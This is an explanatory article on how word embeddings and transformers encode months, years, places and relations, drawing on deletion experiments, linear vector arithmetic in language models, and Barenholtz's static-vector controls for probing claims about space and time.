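They then took a Wikipedia co-occurrence table of 10,000 words and blanked out the entries for the word pairs in each type of analogy. Accuracy fell only slightly, even when they did this for all types at once. Very long vectors did worse because their later components reproduce the irregularities that the deletion introduced. Short vectors lack those components and keep only the broad patterns.

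### The months without each other

Karkada and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of edit for the months. They edited the co-occurrence table, although their abstract mentions removing all sentences in which two months occur together. In the Wikipedia table for 25,000 words, they set P(i,j) for every pair of months, including each month with itself, to P(i)P(j), the value expected if the two words occurred independently. This made all 144 entries of M* among the months zero.

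Vectors of 25,000 numbers would have reproduced those zeros, but Karkada and colleagues calculated vectors of only 1,000 numbers. In these shorter vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They again left out *May* when they calculated the principal components.) The dot products between the months were also close to the original entries. So the compressed vectors had recovered the deleted associations from the rest of the table.

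To find out which other words were responsible, they built much smaller tables. A table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, even with the entries among the months still at zero. With 100 seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good. When the number words from *one* to *seventeen* were used instead, the months came out in no clear order. Words picked at random from the vocabulary also helped, but less, so many words besides obvious ones like *ski* and *beach* seem to carry a weak seasonal signal.

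The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly their vectors lined up with particular months, so these words were expected to contain information about the months. The result is informative because so few of them are enough to produce the circle. The calculation failed to produce a circle with number words, so it does not produce one from just any table with twelve months in it.

### Why other words can restore the circle

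Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects how often many words occur. Here it is the time of year, t. Each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is positive near the peak, negative far from it and zero on average. They assume that once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over the year then gives

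P(i,j) = P(i) P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K is the average of g(u) × g(u + tᵢ − tⱼ) over all times u. How often two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between their peaks. This is the translation symmetry that the theory of the circle had to assume, and it now applies to every seasonal word as well as the months.

For example, suppose each word is 60% more common than average at its peak and 60% less common half a year later, with a cosine wave in between. Then K is 0.18 times the cosine of the angle between the two peaks on the circle of the year. Two words that both peak in January occur together 1.18 times as often as they would by chance, while a January word and a July word occur together 0.82 times as often. PMI is close to K when K is this small, so the following figures use K for both.

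The circle corresponds to two eigenvectors, a sine and a cosine, each with an eigenvalue of 0.18 × N/2 for N evenly spaced words. With 1,200 seasonal words, each eigenvalue is 108. Taken alone, the entries among the twelve months have a largest eigenvalue of 0.18 × 12/2 = 1.08. Deleting these entries therefore changes the table by only about 1% of the strength of the seasonal pattern.

Weyl's inequality guarantees that no eigenvalue moves by more than the size of the change, which is 1.08 here. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the rotation of an eigenvector to roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue. The other eigenvalues in this example are zero, so the gap is 108 and the rotation is at most about 1%. The gap grows with the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144.

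The example can be solved exactly if only the two seasonal components are kept after the deletion. The associations among the months then recover to 98% of their original strength. *December* and *January* both still have a winter word's associations with *ski* and hundreds of other words, so with only two numbers per word, they must get nearly the same vector. Their dot product is then high whatever the entry for that pair was. With only ten evenly spaced seasonal words besides the months, the associations recover to 42% of their original strength and the months form a smaller circle in the same order, while with no other words the associations don't recover at all.

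Real text has many patterns besides the seasons, so Karkada and colleagues extended the model by giving each word yes-or-no attributes as well as a peak season. If the attributes and the season affect co-occurrence independently, the PMI table is a sum of separate parts, and the seasonal eigenvectors do not change. The theorem still gives little information about exact numbers on Wikipedia. It applies to a very large seasonal vocabulary, and the strength of its guarantee depends on the gaps between the seasonal eigenvalues and all the others in the actual table.

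### Deletions that change the result

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, deleted less than 1% of a corpus and almost eliminated the tendency of science words to be closer to male words, and arts words to female words, in the resulting embeddings. For each of eight science words and eight arts words, they took its average cosine with eight male words and subtracted its average cosine with eight female words. The bias score is the average difference for science words minus the average difference for arts words, divided by the standard deviation across all sixteen words.

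Their main corpus was 1.4 million *New York Times* articles. Retraining GloVe without each article in turn was impractical, so they estimated the effect of each removal. They subtracted the article's word pairs from the co-occurrence counts, then used the slope and curvature of the loss to calculate where the vectors of the affected test words would move, keeping all other parameters fixed. To check the estimates, they removed whole sets of articles and retrained. The predicted and actual scores had a squared correlation of at least 0.985 for every combination of corpus and bias test.

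Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe also reduced the bias score in CBOW word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11. Analogy accuracy did not change significantly. In GloVe, removing just 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the bias. The choice of articles mattered much more than their number. Across two corpora and two kinds of bias, removing a targeted set of articles changed the bias score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets.

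This doesn't contradict the month experiment. Brunet and colleagues picked articles because the calculation predicted that removing them would change the score, whereas the months' entries were chosen for what they were about. The score also depends on only 32 words. Many of the most influential articles contained *astronomy* or *hers*, the rarest words in their groups. An obituary of a male astronomer can noticeably change the vector of *astronomy*, but no small set of articles contains most of the evidence about winter. Brunet and colleagues regard this sensitivity to rare words as a weakness of the measure. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the vectors have lost their gender associations in general.

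They did share one finding with the month experiment. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related words together with male or female ones. A search for sentences that pair the test words directly would have missed these articles.

### Evidence that is sufficient but not necessary

The month experiment shows that the circle can form without the associations among the months, because the associations with other seasonal words are enough to produce it. The calculation from the twelve-by-twelve table shows that the associations among the months are also enough by themselves. Since either source is enough, removing one doesn't show how much it contributes in ordinary text, where both are present.

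The latent variable has a similar limitation. The model explains why many words share a seasonal pattern, but the experiments establish only that the pattern is redundant in the table. They don't test whether words occur independently once the time of year is fixed.

For transformers, deleting text could help show whether the circle comes from statements about the order of the months or from the same seasonal associations as in word2vec. Pretraining a network without any passage that mentions two months would remove those statements but keep most of the seasonal associations. If the circle still appeared, that would be evidence against the statements as its source. The experiment would have to delete text, as Chiang and colleagues did, because a transformer has no co-occurrence table to edit. It would also share a drawback of their method, since the network could learn from the edited text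 that months don't appear together.

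## Measurements on transformers: which predictions hold

The theory of word vectors makes no promises about transformers, so only measurement can show whether the same shapes appear there.

### Months, years and states in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues looked for the predicted shapes in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. They used the months, the years 1700 to 2020 and the 48 contiguous US states. They put each one at the end of a short prompt, such as "The month of the year is January" or "In the year 1776", and recorded the activation at the last token after every layer. They then calculated principal components for each of the three sets, as they had for word vectors.

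In their plots, Gemma's months lie on a circle in calendar order, and its years lie on a curve that bends like the predicted one. Twelve points placed on a circle at random would be in calendar order about once in 20 million attempts, so chance does not explain the order. The researchers estimated the free parameters of the predicted curves from Wikipedia and did not adjust them to fit Gemma. But they compared the curves by eye, whereas Storan and colleagues measured the match numerically for word vectors. The measurements therefore support the overall shapes better than they support the predicted size of each wave.

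Years are an odd case because Gemma has no vector for *1776*. Its tokenizer splits the number into four digits, so the recorded activation belongs to the final 6, and attention has to bring in the other three. The activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other because their prompts end in the same digits, an effect the theory doesn't predict. Gemma has to assemble each year from digits, so its timeline can't be copied from static vectors for years, yet it still looks like the curve that word vectors form.

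For the states, Karkada and colleagues added a second model, EmbeddingGemma, which has 308 million parameters and turns a whole text into one vector of 768 numbers. In both models, the leading components vary slowly across the map, much like those of the artificial matrix based on distance. With Gemma 2 2B, they first had to leave out the largest component because it separates states whose names take two tokens, such as West Virginia and New York, from the others, and so reflects the tokenizer rather than geography.

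Karkada and colleagues conclude that their predictions carry over to "a diverse set of larger sequence models". Their own measurements cover two models from one family, though other researchers had already reported circles, timelines and maps in other language models.

### The case of *May*

In word vectors, *May* lies off the circle formed by the other months because *may* is also an auxiliary verb. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, *May* was out of place at every layer. When they put "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded over successive layers.

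The network is the same in both cases, so the preceding words must make the difference. Storan and colleagues had to separate the two senses of *May* beforehand for their word vectors. The transformer separates them itself from context, and Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain how. Pair statistics could still produce the circle that *May* returns to.

### Turning countries into capitals by adding a vector

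A transformer could contain the same geometric patterns as word2vec without using them. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether models answer some questions by adding a fixed vector, much as one can get from *king* to *queen* in word2vec.

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Attention and the feedforward network each add their output to the running vector at that position. After the last layer, the model compares the running vector with an output vector for every token and predicts the token with the highest score. Merullo and colleagues made this comparison after each layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point.

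Each prompt contained one solved example followed by a new question. When GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model from OpenAI, was asked for the capital of Poland, its running vector decoded as *Poland* in layers 15 to 18 and as *Warsaw* from layer 19 on. In most of the models tested, which ranged up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the subject of the question also appeared first and was then replaced by the answer. The main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalizing the first letter of a word, and giving the past tense of 1,567 verbs.

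The feedforward network in layer 19 caused the switch from *Poland* to *Warsaw*. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that this network added, then ran the model on unrelated text that repeated three random words and a country, as in *table mug free China*. This text leads the model to predict *China* and contains nothing to suggest a capital. As the model processed the text, they replaced the output of the feedforward networks in the last six layers with the saved vector.

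This is a demanding test because those six networks all added the same vector, taken from a question about Poland, and so could no longer supply any information about China. If *Beijing* still ranks first, the step from country to capital must be similar for the two countries.

| Task | Right answer ranked first | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitalizing the first letter | 53.5% | 4% |
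| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The right capital rose from about tenth place to third on average, so the vector carries information about the relation. But it singled out the right city in only about a fifth of cases, and sometimes produced a wrong one, such as Vienna for Armenia. Word2vec's offsets similarly lead to capital cities in general more reliably than to the right one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the intervention again worked well for capitalizing words but had weak effects on capital cities and past tense. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve these tasks in a less general way, or that the intervention needs different settings for each model.

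The most successful task, capitalizing a word, is also the least like word2vec. It changes a word's spelling but not its meaning, and Karkada and colleagues' word vectors could not represent it because the text was converted to lower case first. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests why arithmetic on meaning is harder in a transformer. An activation for *boat* also has to represent that the word is in lower case, starts with *b* and rhymes with *coat*. If most of an activation has nothing to do with meaning, word2vec-style arithmetic should work only within the part that represents meaning.

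Merullo and colleagues also examined three relations that are not one-to-one, a type that static embeddings typically handle poorly: an animal and its kind, a person and their nationality, and a country and its official language. GPT2-Medium got 73% of the nationalities and 71% of the languages right, but the subject of the question never became prominent in the middle layers. The model apparently answers these questions in some other way.

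GPT2-Medium's failures don't always match word2vec's. Plurals are one-to-one, and inflections like them have the most parallel offsets in word2vec, but GPT2-Medium seems to use the mechanism for plurals only some of the time. The evidence on these additional relations is weaker than for the three main tasks because it comes from decoding the layers rather than inserting vectors.

The mechanism also seems to matter only when a model has to recall something from training. Removing 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM reduced its accuracy on the colour words to 1% when it had to supply the capital letter itself. When the prompt already contained the word in the required form, so that BLOOM could copy it, accuracy dropped by only 17%. Word2vec has no equivalent of copying from the prompt.

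### How often a model has to see a fact

Word2vec's geometry depends on how often words occur together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same is true of transformers, using 24 factual relations, such as a country and its largest city or a company and its chief executive.

They used a looser definition of linearity than the word2vec offset. If s is the activation for the subject in a middle layer and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

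o ≈ Ws + b

for every pair in the relation. A word2vec offset is the special case where W leaves s unchanged and only b does any work. They estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s affect o.

Their main measure, causality, is the share of cases in which they could use this formula to change the model's answer to a chosen alternative. For example, they would edit the activation for Miles Davis so that the model predicts he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation that scores above 0.9 counts as almost perfectly linear.

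They then counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, which come with their training data, they could do this at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The average count for a relation correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Relations were consistently linear above about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It didn't matter when in training a relation reached the threshold for its model, so a frequent relation could already be linear at the first checkpoint.

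A model can recall a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together only 21 times on average.

These results connect transformers to co-occurrence, but they don't confirm the theory of word2vec. The solvable model's target, M*, depends on how often two words occur together relative to chance. Repeating the corpus once would double every count but leave M* the same, so the geometry of the best solution can't explain a threshold in absolute counts. The threshold is easier to explain by training time, since the solvable model also needs enough training before a feature appears.

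Co-occurrence counts also don't distinguish mere association from explicit statements of a relation. *Paris* and *France* share many sequences, and many of those include the statement that Paris is the capital. A network that learned only from such statements could show the same correlation. The researchers also estimated counts from the quality of the linear fit. When they applied a formula fitted to OLMo to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of an object's true frequency 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. They considered the estimates of co-occurrence counts barely better than that baseline, partly because most of those counts are similar.

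### A table for next-token prediction

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) extends factorization to the task that language models learn. Its table has a row for every word and a column for every context, meaning the whole preceding text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training data and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting each column's average from its entries gives the matrix that, according to the theory, a well-trained model implicitly factorizes.

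For example, suppose there are four words, *dog*, *shark*, *apple* and *tulip*, and six contexts. Either animal can follow "The organism that moves is", and either plant can follow "The organism that uses sunlight for food is". Each of the other four contexts allows only one word, as in "The organism that barks is". After the subtraction, a context with two possible words has entries of ½ for those words and −½ for the other two. A context with one possible word has ¾ for that word and −¼ for the other three.

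Singular value decomposition splits this table into three patterns. The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the contrasts between the two animals and between the two plants each have a strength of 1. The animal-plant contrast is stronger because of the two shared contexts, without which all three patterns would have a strength of 1.

Stronger patterns also come first in training, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The contrast between animals and plants would take about 58% as long to learn as the finer contrasts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis saw this order in a two-layer transformer trained on similar sentences. The model could tell animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, but learned finer distinctions, such as whether something lives in water, only between passes 40 and 200.

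The theory leaves out a lot to get this result:

- The model can choose any vector it likes for each context, as if the architecture imposed no limits. Two contexts that differ by one unimportant word have nothing in common unless the same words follow them.
- The vectors need at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words. Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,304 numbers per vector.
- The proof about the order of learning replaces the usual loss with squared error.
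- The geometry is the limit that training would approach if it went on forever. The centred table is itself an approximation to the exact answer, which the researchers back up with experiments but can prove only in symmetric cases.

The table also doesn't record how often a word follows a context. If *January* and *July* can follow the same contexts, the theory gives them the same vector, even if one is far more common after "heavy snow in". The circle of months depends on these differences in frequency, so the theory can't explain it as it stands. Real training stops well short of the limit, so frequencies presumably still matter in practice. The theory also describes only the output vectors of words and the final vectors of contexts, while Karkada and colleagues measured activations throughout the network.

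Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the idea on small samples of real text, with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Single patterns from the table mostly had no clear meaning. But when they grouped words by whether they scored positively or negatively on each of the strongest five to seven patterns, the groups included past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. They also found meaningful groups in GPT-2, but they took those patterns from GPT-2's own vectors, because building and factorizing a table for its training text would have taken a lot of computation. That experiment shows that the vectors have structure but doesn't compare it with the text.

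### Short patterns first

If transformers learn pair statistics before anything more complicated, they could build on the geometry of word vectors. Karkada and colleagues favour this view. The broadest recent evidence comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025).

They examined 1,418 snapshots of models during training, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but they also trained two other types of model, Mamba and RWKV. For about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen, they compared the probability the model assigned to the word with the probability estimated from counts of n-grams, which are sequences of n words. The 1-gram probability is the word's frequency, the 2-gram probability also takes into account the word before it, and so on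 up to 5-grams.

The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies most closely, then 2-grams, then 3-grams and longer sequences. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. This progression was the same in all three types of model. When the three were trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

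Michaelov and colleagues also tested a measure closer to word2vec, the cosine between a word's fastText vector and the average vector of its context. It correlated with the models' predictions after the first 10 to 100 steps. Together with word frequency and n-grams, it accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities. Part of its contribution is hard to separate from that of frequency, because similarities from one of the two sets of fastText vectors correlated with word frequency at 0.67 to 0.69.

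This supports the claim about the order of learning, but it is evidence about predictions, not geometry. N-grams also differ from the statistics that word2vec uses, since they depend on word order and cover only adjacent words. And because the resemblance to 2-grams fades, an arrangement of words learned at that stage might not survive to the end of training. Later computations might be built on it or replace it. Tracking the circle of months across training snapshots would show which.

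### One cause or several

The most direct test of what causes a transformer's geometry is to retrain it on edited text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues did this for the numbers 0 to 999 in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), training models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text.

They first put the number vectors in numerical order and looked for waves, meaning components that repeat at regular intervals. Waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers stood out in every model they examined, including large transformers, other types of language model, and the static embeddings GloVe and fastText. The same waves stood out even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. By this measure, all of these had converged on the same representation.

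They then trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 (the remainder for 10 is the last digit). On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored at chance after training on the same text, although its wave for 10 was stronger than the transformer's.

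Fu and colleagues explain this with a simple construction. Give each number n the value

A × (last digit) + B × (the number formed by the other digits).

With A = 1 and B = 0, the value of 37 is 7, and a probe can read off the last digit. With A = 1 and B = 1, the numbers 37, 46, 55 and 64 all have the value 10, so a probe can no longer recover the last digit from the value. The wave is still as strong as before, because the values of numbers ending in 7 are still exactly 1 higher on average than those of numbers ending in 6. Something similar happens in the LSTM.

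Detecting a wave somewhere in Gemma's activations would be weak evidence of a usable calendar. The circle of months is stronger evidence because it appears in the leading principal components, so no larger source of variation among the months hides it. Gemma's representations of states come closer to having the LSTM's problem, because their largest component is related to the number of tokens in the state's name.

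When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the waves remained but the probes fell to chance. So frequencies alone produce the waves, but the structure the probes read depends on co-occurrence. Moving intact sequences of numbers into other texts, away from their usual surroundings, substantially reduced the probes' accuracy. Limiting each text to two numbers mainly hurt the probes for 5 and 10, as did very short contexts. The probes' accuracy therefore depends on both the words around a number and the other numbers near it.

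This is better causal evidence than any match between shapes, and it favours text statistics as the common cause. But the same statistics didn't produce the same result in every network. The LSTM reached high accuracy only after the researchers added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The choice of optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, also mattered.

Training on a different task can produce the same structure. Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition problems, so the numbers never co-occurred in ordinary text. When the answer took several tokens, the models developed circular representations of numbers, because each token of the answer requires a sum that wraps around to zero at 1,000. When the answer fitted in one token, the results varied. Parallel directions don't require text either. Yang and colleagues measured them in an image network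 trained on pictures of simple shapes, although the alignment levelled off well below perfect.

Similarity between models is a poor guide to why they are similar. Fu and colleagues contrast their results with a broader argument by Huh and colleagues (2024) that different kinds of models, including models of images and of text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. That argument relies on an overall comparison of which items each model treats as similar, which can show that two models agree without showing that they represent a particular concept in the same usable form. Colours raise the same issue. Some language models trained only on text arrange hues in a wheel. Karkada and colleagues suggest that word statistics may be responsible, but they present this as an assumption.

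For months, years and places, the simpler explanation is that word embeddings and transformers both get their structure from text statistics. The statistics are present in the training data, transformers learn short patterns early, and the predicted shapes appear in transformers even though the predictions were not fitted to them. But transformers could also learn these shapes from explicit statements about the calendar or questions about dates. Testing this would require retraining a transformer on text with edited months, as Fu and colleagues did with numbers.

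Another test needs no retraining. Both explanations predict a smooth curve for the years, but only co-occurrence predicts that the curve will have kinks at the two world wars, as it does in the Wikipedia vectors. If a network had inferred the timeline from the order of the numbers, there would be no reason to expect them. If a transformer's curve had kinks in the same places, and their size varied with how much of its training text was about the wars, that would be much more specific evidence for co-occurrence than the curve's overall shape.

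## Word vectors as a control for probing results

In the comparisons so far, researchers started with a theory of word vectors and looked for its predictions in transformers. Others have trained probes on transformer activations and drawn conclusions about what the models represent. Barenholtz repeated the analyses from three such studies, one on places and dates, one on emotions and one on pain, using static word vectors.

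### The three claims

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models only collect correlations or also build a model of the world that the text describes. They ran names through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with up to 70 billion parameters, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. The names included 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. In the largest model, a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out places with an R² of 0.91 and the death years of held-out figures with an R² of 0.84. For locations within New York City, the R² was only 0.36. Larger models did better, and nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones. They concluded that modern language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model".

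Gurnee and Tegmark also raised an objection to their own result. The model might have only a separate label for each country and no information about where countries are. A probe could still multiply each label by that country's latitude and add the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place tested, they measured the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. This share is 0 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called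 this weak evidence for a map, because a hierarchy of labels that doesn't follow national borders could have the same effect.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a direction for each of many emotions, and that these directions carry over between contexts and influence what the model writes. They call the directions functional emotions, without implying that the model feels anything. As evidence that the directions encode emotion concepts and not just emotion words, they used stories written from a prompt that prohibited the emotion's name and its synonyms.

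*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) makes the most contentious claim, reporting a direction for pain in the activations of 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 200 sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and half controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad events, painless bodily sensations and neutral matters. One version of the set follows a rigid template, and another uses more natural language. They added "I feel:" to each sentence and ran it through the models. To find the direction, they subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removed the directions along which the controls varied most. The result separates pain from the controls in every model. Insults aimed at the model activate it but a user's suffering does not, and adding it to the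 activations changes the model's behaviour.

### Geography in text before large language models

Researchers had recovered maps from text long before these studies. *Language encodes geographical information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) showed that the way people use place names indicates roughly where the places are. Louwerse and Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta and colleagues, 2015) applied probes to word vectors.

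*Do language models know the way to Rome?* (Liétard et al., 2021) came closest to the later work on Llama-2. It probed both word vectors and small language models for the coordinates of cities and for whether two countries share a border, and concluded that the models had learned only limited geography. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the study's largest model had only 345 million parameters, about a two-hundredth the size of Llama-2-70B. They also criticized the earlier research on word vectors for using only a few hundred well-known cities and finding fairly weak correlations.

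That criticism leaves open how word vectors would do on the larger set of names.

### The same names, with and without a network

Barenholtz used the names Gurnee and Tegmark had released and kept their split into training and test items. He represented each name by averaging the GloVe, word2vec or fastText vectors of its words. Google trained the word2vec vectors, a widely used set, on news text with the CBOW variant. As in the original study, the probe was ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights.

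For comparison, he ran the names through Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. He chose the layer for each model using only training items. His Llama-2-7B probes closely replicated the published results, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79.

GloVe has a vector for at least one word in 85% of the place names and 98% of the personal names. The following R² values are for the test items with at least one such word, 6,690 places and 7,316 people.

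| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, token embeddings only | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Word vectors therefore account for about half of the variance, and the transformers account for clearly more. An earlier version of the study reported higher values for word vectors, between 0.66 and 0.87 for coordinates, but it used only 100 major cities. The drop to about 0.5 on thousands of less famous places supports Gurnee and Tegmark's complaint that a few hundred well-known cities are an easy test.

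The third row uses the average of the vectors that Llama-2 looks up for a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them. The comparison between this row and the last is the best controlled in the table, because both come from the same network and training text. GloVe learned from 6 billion tokens and Llama-2 from 2 trillion, so the amount of text alone could explain a difference between them. Llama-2's token embeddings do about as well as GloVe, so most of the improvement comes from what the layers do with the name. The number of dimensions also explains little of the improvement. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2's activations to 300 principal components, the same number of dimensions as a GloVe vector, the R² values fell only to 0.86 and 0.87.

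The layers can work out which place or person a name refers to, but averaging the vectors for *New* and *York* doesn't identify a city. Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors avoid this problem because each one represents a single Wikipedia article. They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, so the next comparison covers fewer test items (5,984 places and 4,707 figures) and its values aren't directly comparable with those above.

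| Representation | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Median error | Year of death R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word vectors | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

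The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, and their R² on year of death is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. The items that have entity vectors are also easier. Llama-2 scores about 0.9 on places that have one but only about 0.7 on places that don't.

The entity vectors compare less well on median error. Half of Llama-2's predictions are within 758 km of the true location, roughly the distance from London to Geneva. For the entity vectors, the figure is 2,448 km, roughly the distance from London to Athens. Even Pythia has half the median error of the entity vectors, although their R² is nearly the same.

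This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can dominate it. Suppose one probe misses the latitude of each of ten places by 20 degrees, while another misses nine of them by 5 degrees and the tenth by 61. The squared errors total 4,000 for the first probe and 3,946 for the second, so their R² is almost the same, but the median error is 20 degrees for the first and 5 for the second. Pythia's probe presumably resembles the second, which most people would say produces the better map. Whether static vectors match a transformer therefore depends on the choice of score.

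### What the probe reads in a word vector

To see what a probe could be using, Barenholtz took about 16,000 common words and calculated how similar each word's GloVe vector was to each place's vector. He then correlated these similarities with the places' latitude and longitude.

Words in British spelling, such as *organising*, *centred* and *learnt*, are closer to places in the east. Words associated with American universities and cities, such as *ucla*, *purdue* and *anaheim*, are closer to places in the west. Places in the south are closer to *madagascar*, *australians* and *dengue*. The words closer to places in the north are an odd mixture that includes *theorem*, *xerox* and *caterpillar*, and Barenholtz does not try to interpret them. None of the words refers to a coordinate, but correlations for single words reach 0.45, and a linear probe adds up many such weak clues.

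No single kind of word seems essential. Barenholtz removed the directions spanned by country names from the place vectors and trained the probe again. R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched sets of random words. In the earlier version with 100 cities, removing country names had lowered R² by 0.41, and the study described them as the dominant source of the signal. On the full dataset, country names matter more than other categories, but most of the information remains without them.

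### Country labels or a map

Word associations are well suited to identifying a place's country, because texts about places in the same country share words for their common language, currency, institutions and neighbours. Barenholtz therefore asked how much of the transformers' advantage consists of identifying the right country or century.

He first calculated how well one could do with that knowledge alone. He gave every test place the average coordinates of the training places in its country, so all French test places get the same point somewhere in the middle of France. He calls this predictor an oracle because it is given the correct country. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's. An oracle for the century of death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

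A high R² thus requires no knowledge of where places lie within a country. Barenholtz measured that knowledge separately by correlating predicted and true positions after subtracting the average of each continent or country.

| Representation | Within continents, latitude | Within continents, longitude | Within countries, latitude | Within countries, longitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
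| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Country oracle | 0.92 | 0.82 | – | – |

Llama-2 orders places within a continent far better than GloVe does, but the oracle does better still, so the whole improvement could come from identifying the right country. Within countries, Llama-2 does poorly and GloVe hardly beats chance. For historical figures, no correlation within centuries is above 0.12. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for its true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. On balance, the differences that the probe predicted within countries therefore made its predictions less accurate.

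Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in the kind of coarse sorting that associations provide. The figures support this as a description, but they don't show that the model has country labels instead of a map, because a blurred map would produce similar figures. Suppose the locations of places in a country have a standard deviation of 200 km, and a map's random errors have a standard deviation of 800 km. The correlation within the country would be 200/√(200² + 800²), or about 0.24, even though the map has no country labels. The same map would be quite accurate on the scale of the world.

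### Removing what word vectors predict

The two kinds of vector might reach similar scores from different information. To test for overlap, Barenholtz fitted a linear formula that predicts a transformer's activation for a name from the static vector for the same name. He then subtracted the prediction from the activation and trained a new probe on the remainder.

The part of the activations that the static word vectors predicted made up a third or less of the variation, but removing it removed most of the information the probe reads. Llama-2's R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors, and its R² for year of death fell from 0.78 to about 0.3. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions had almost no effect. Neither did repeating the procedure with each static vector assigned to the wrong name.

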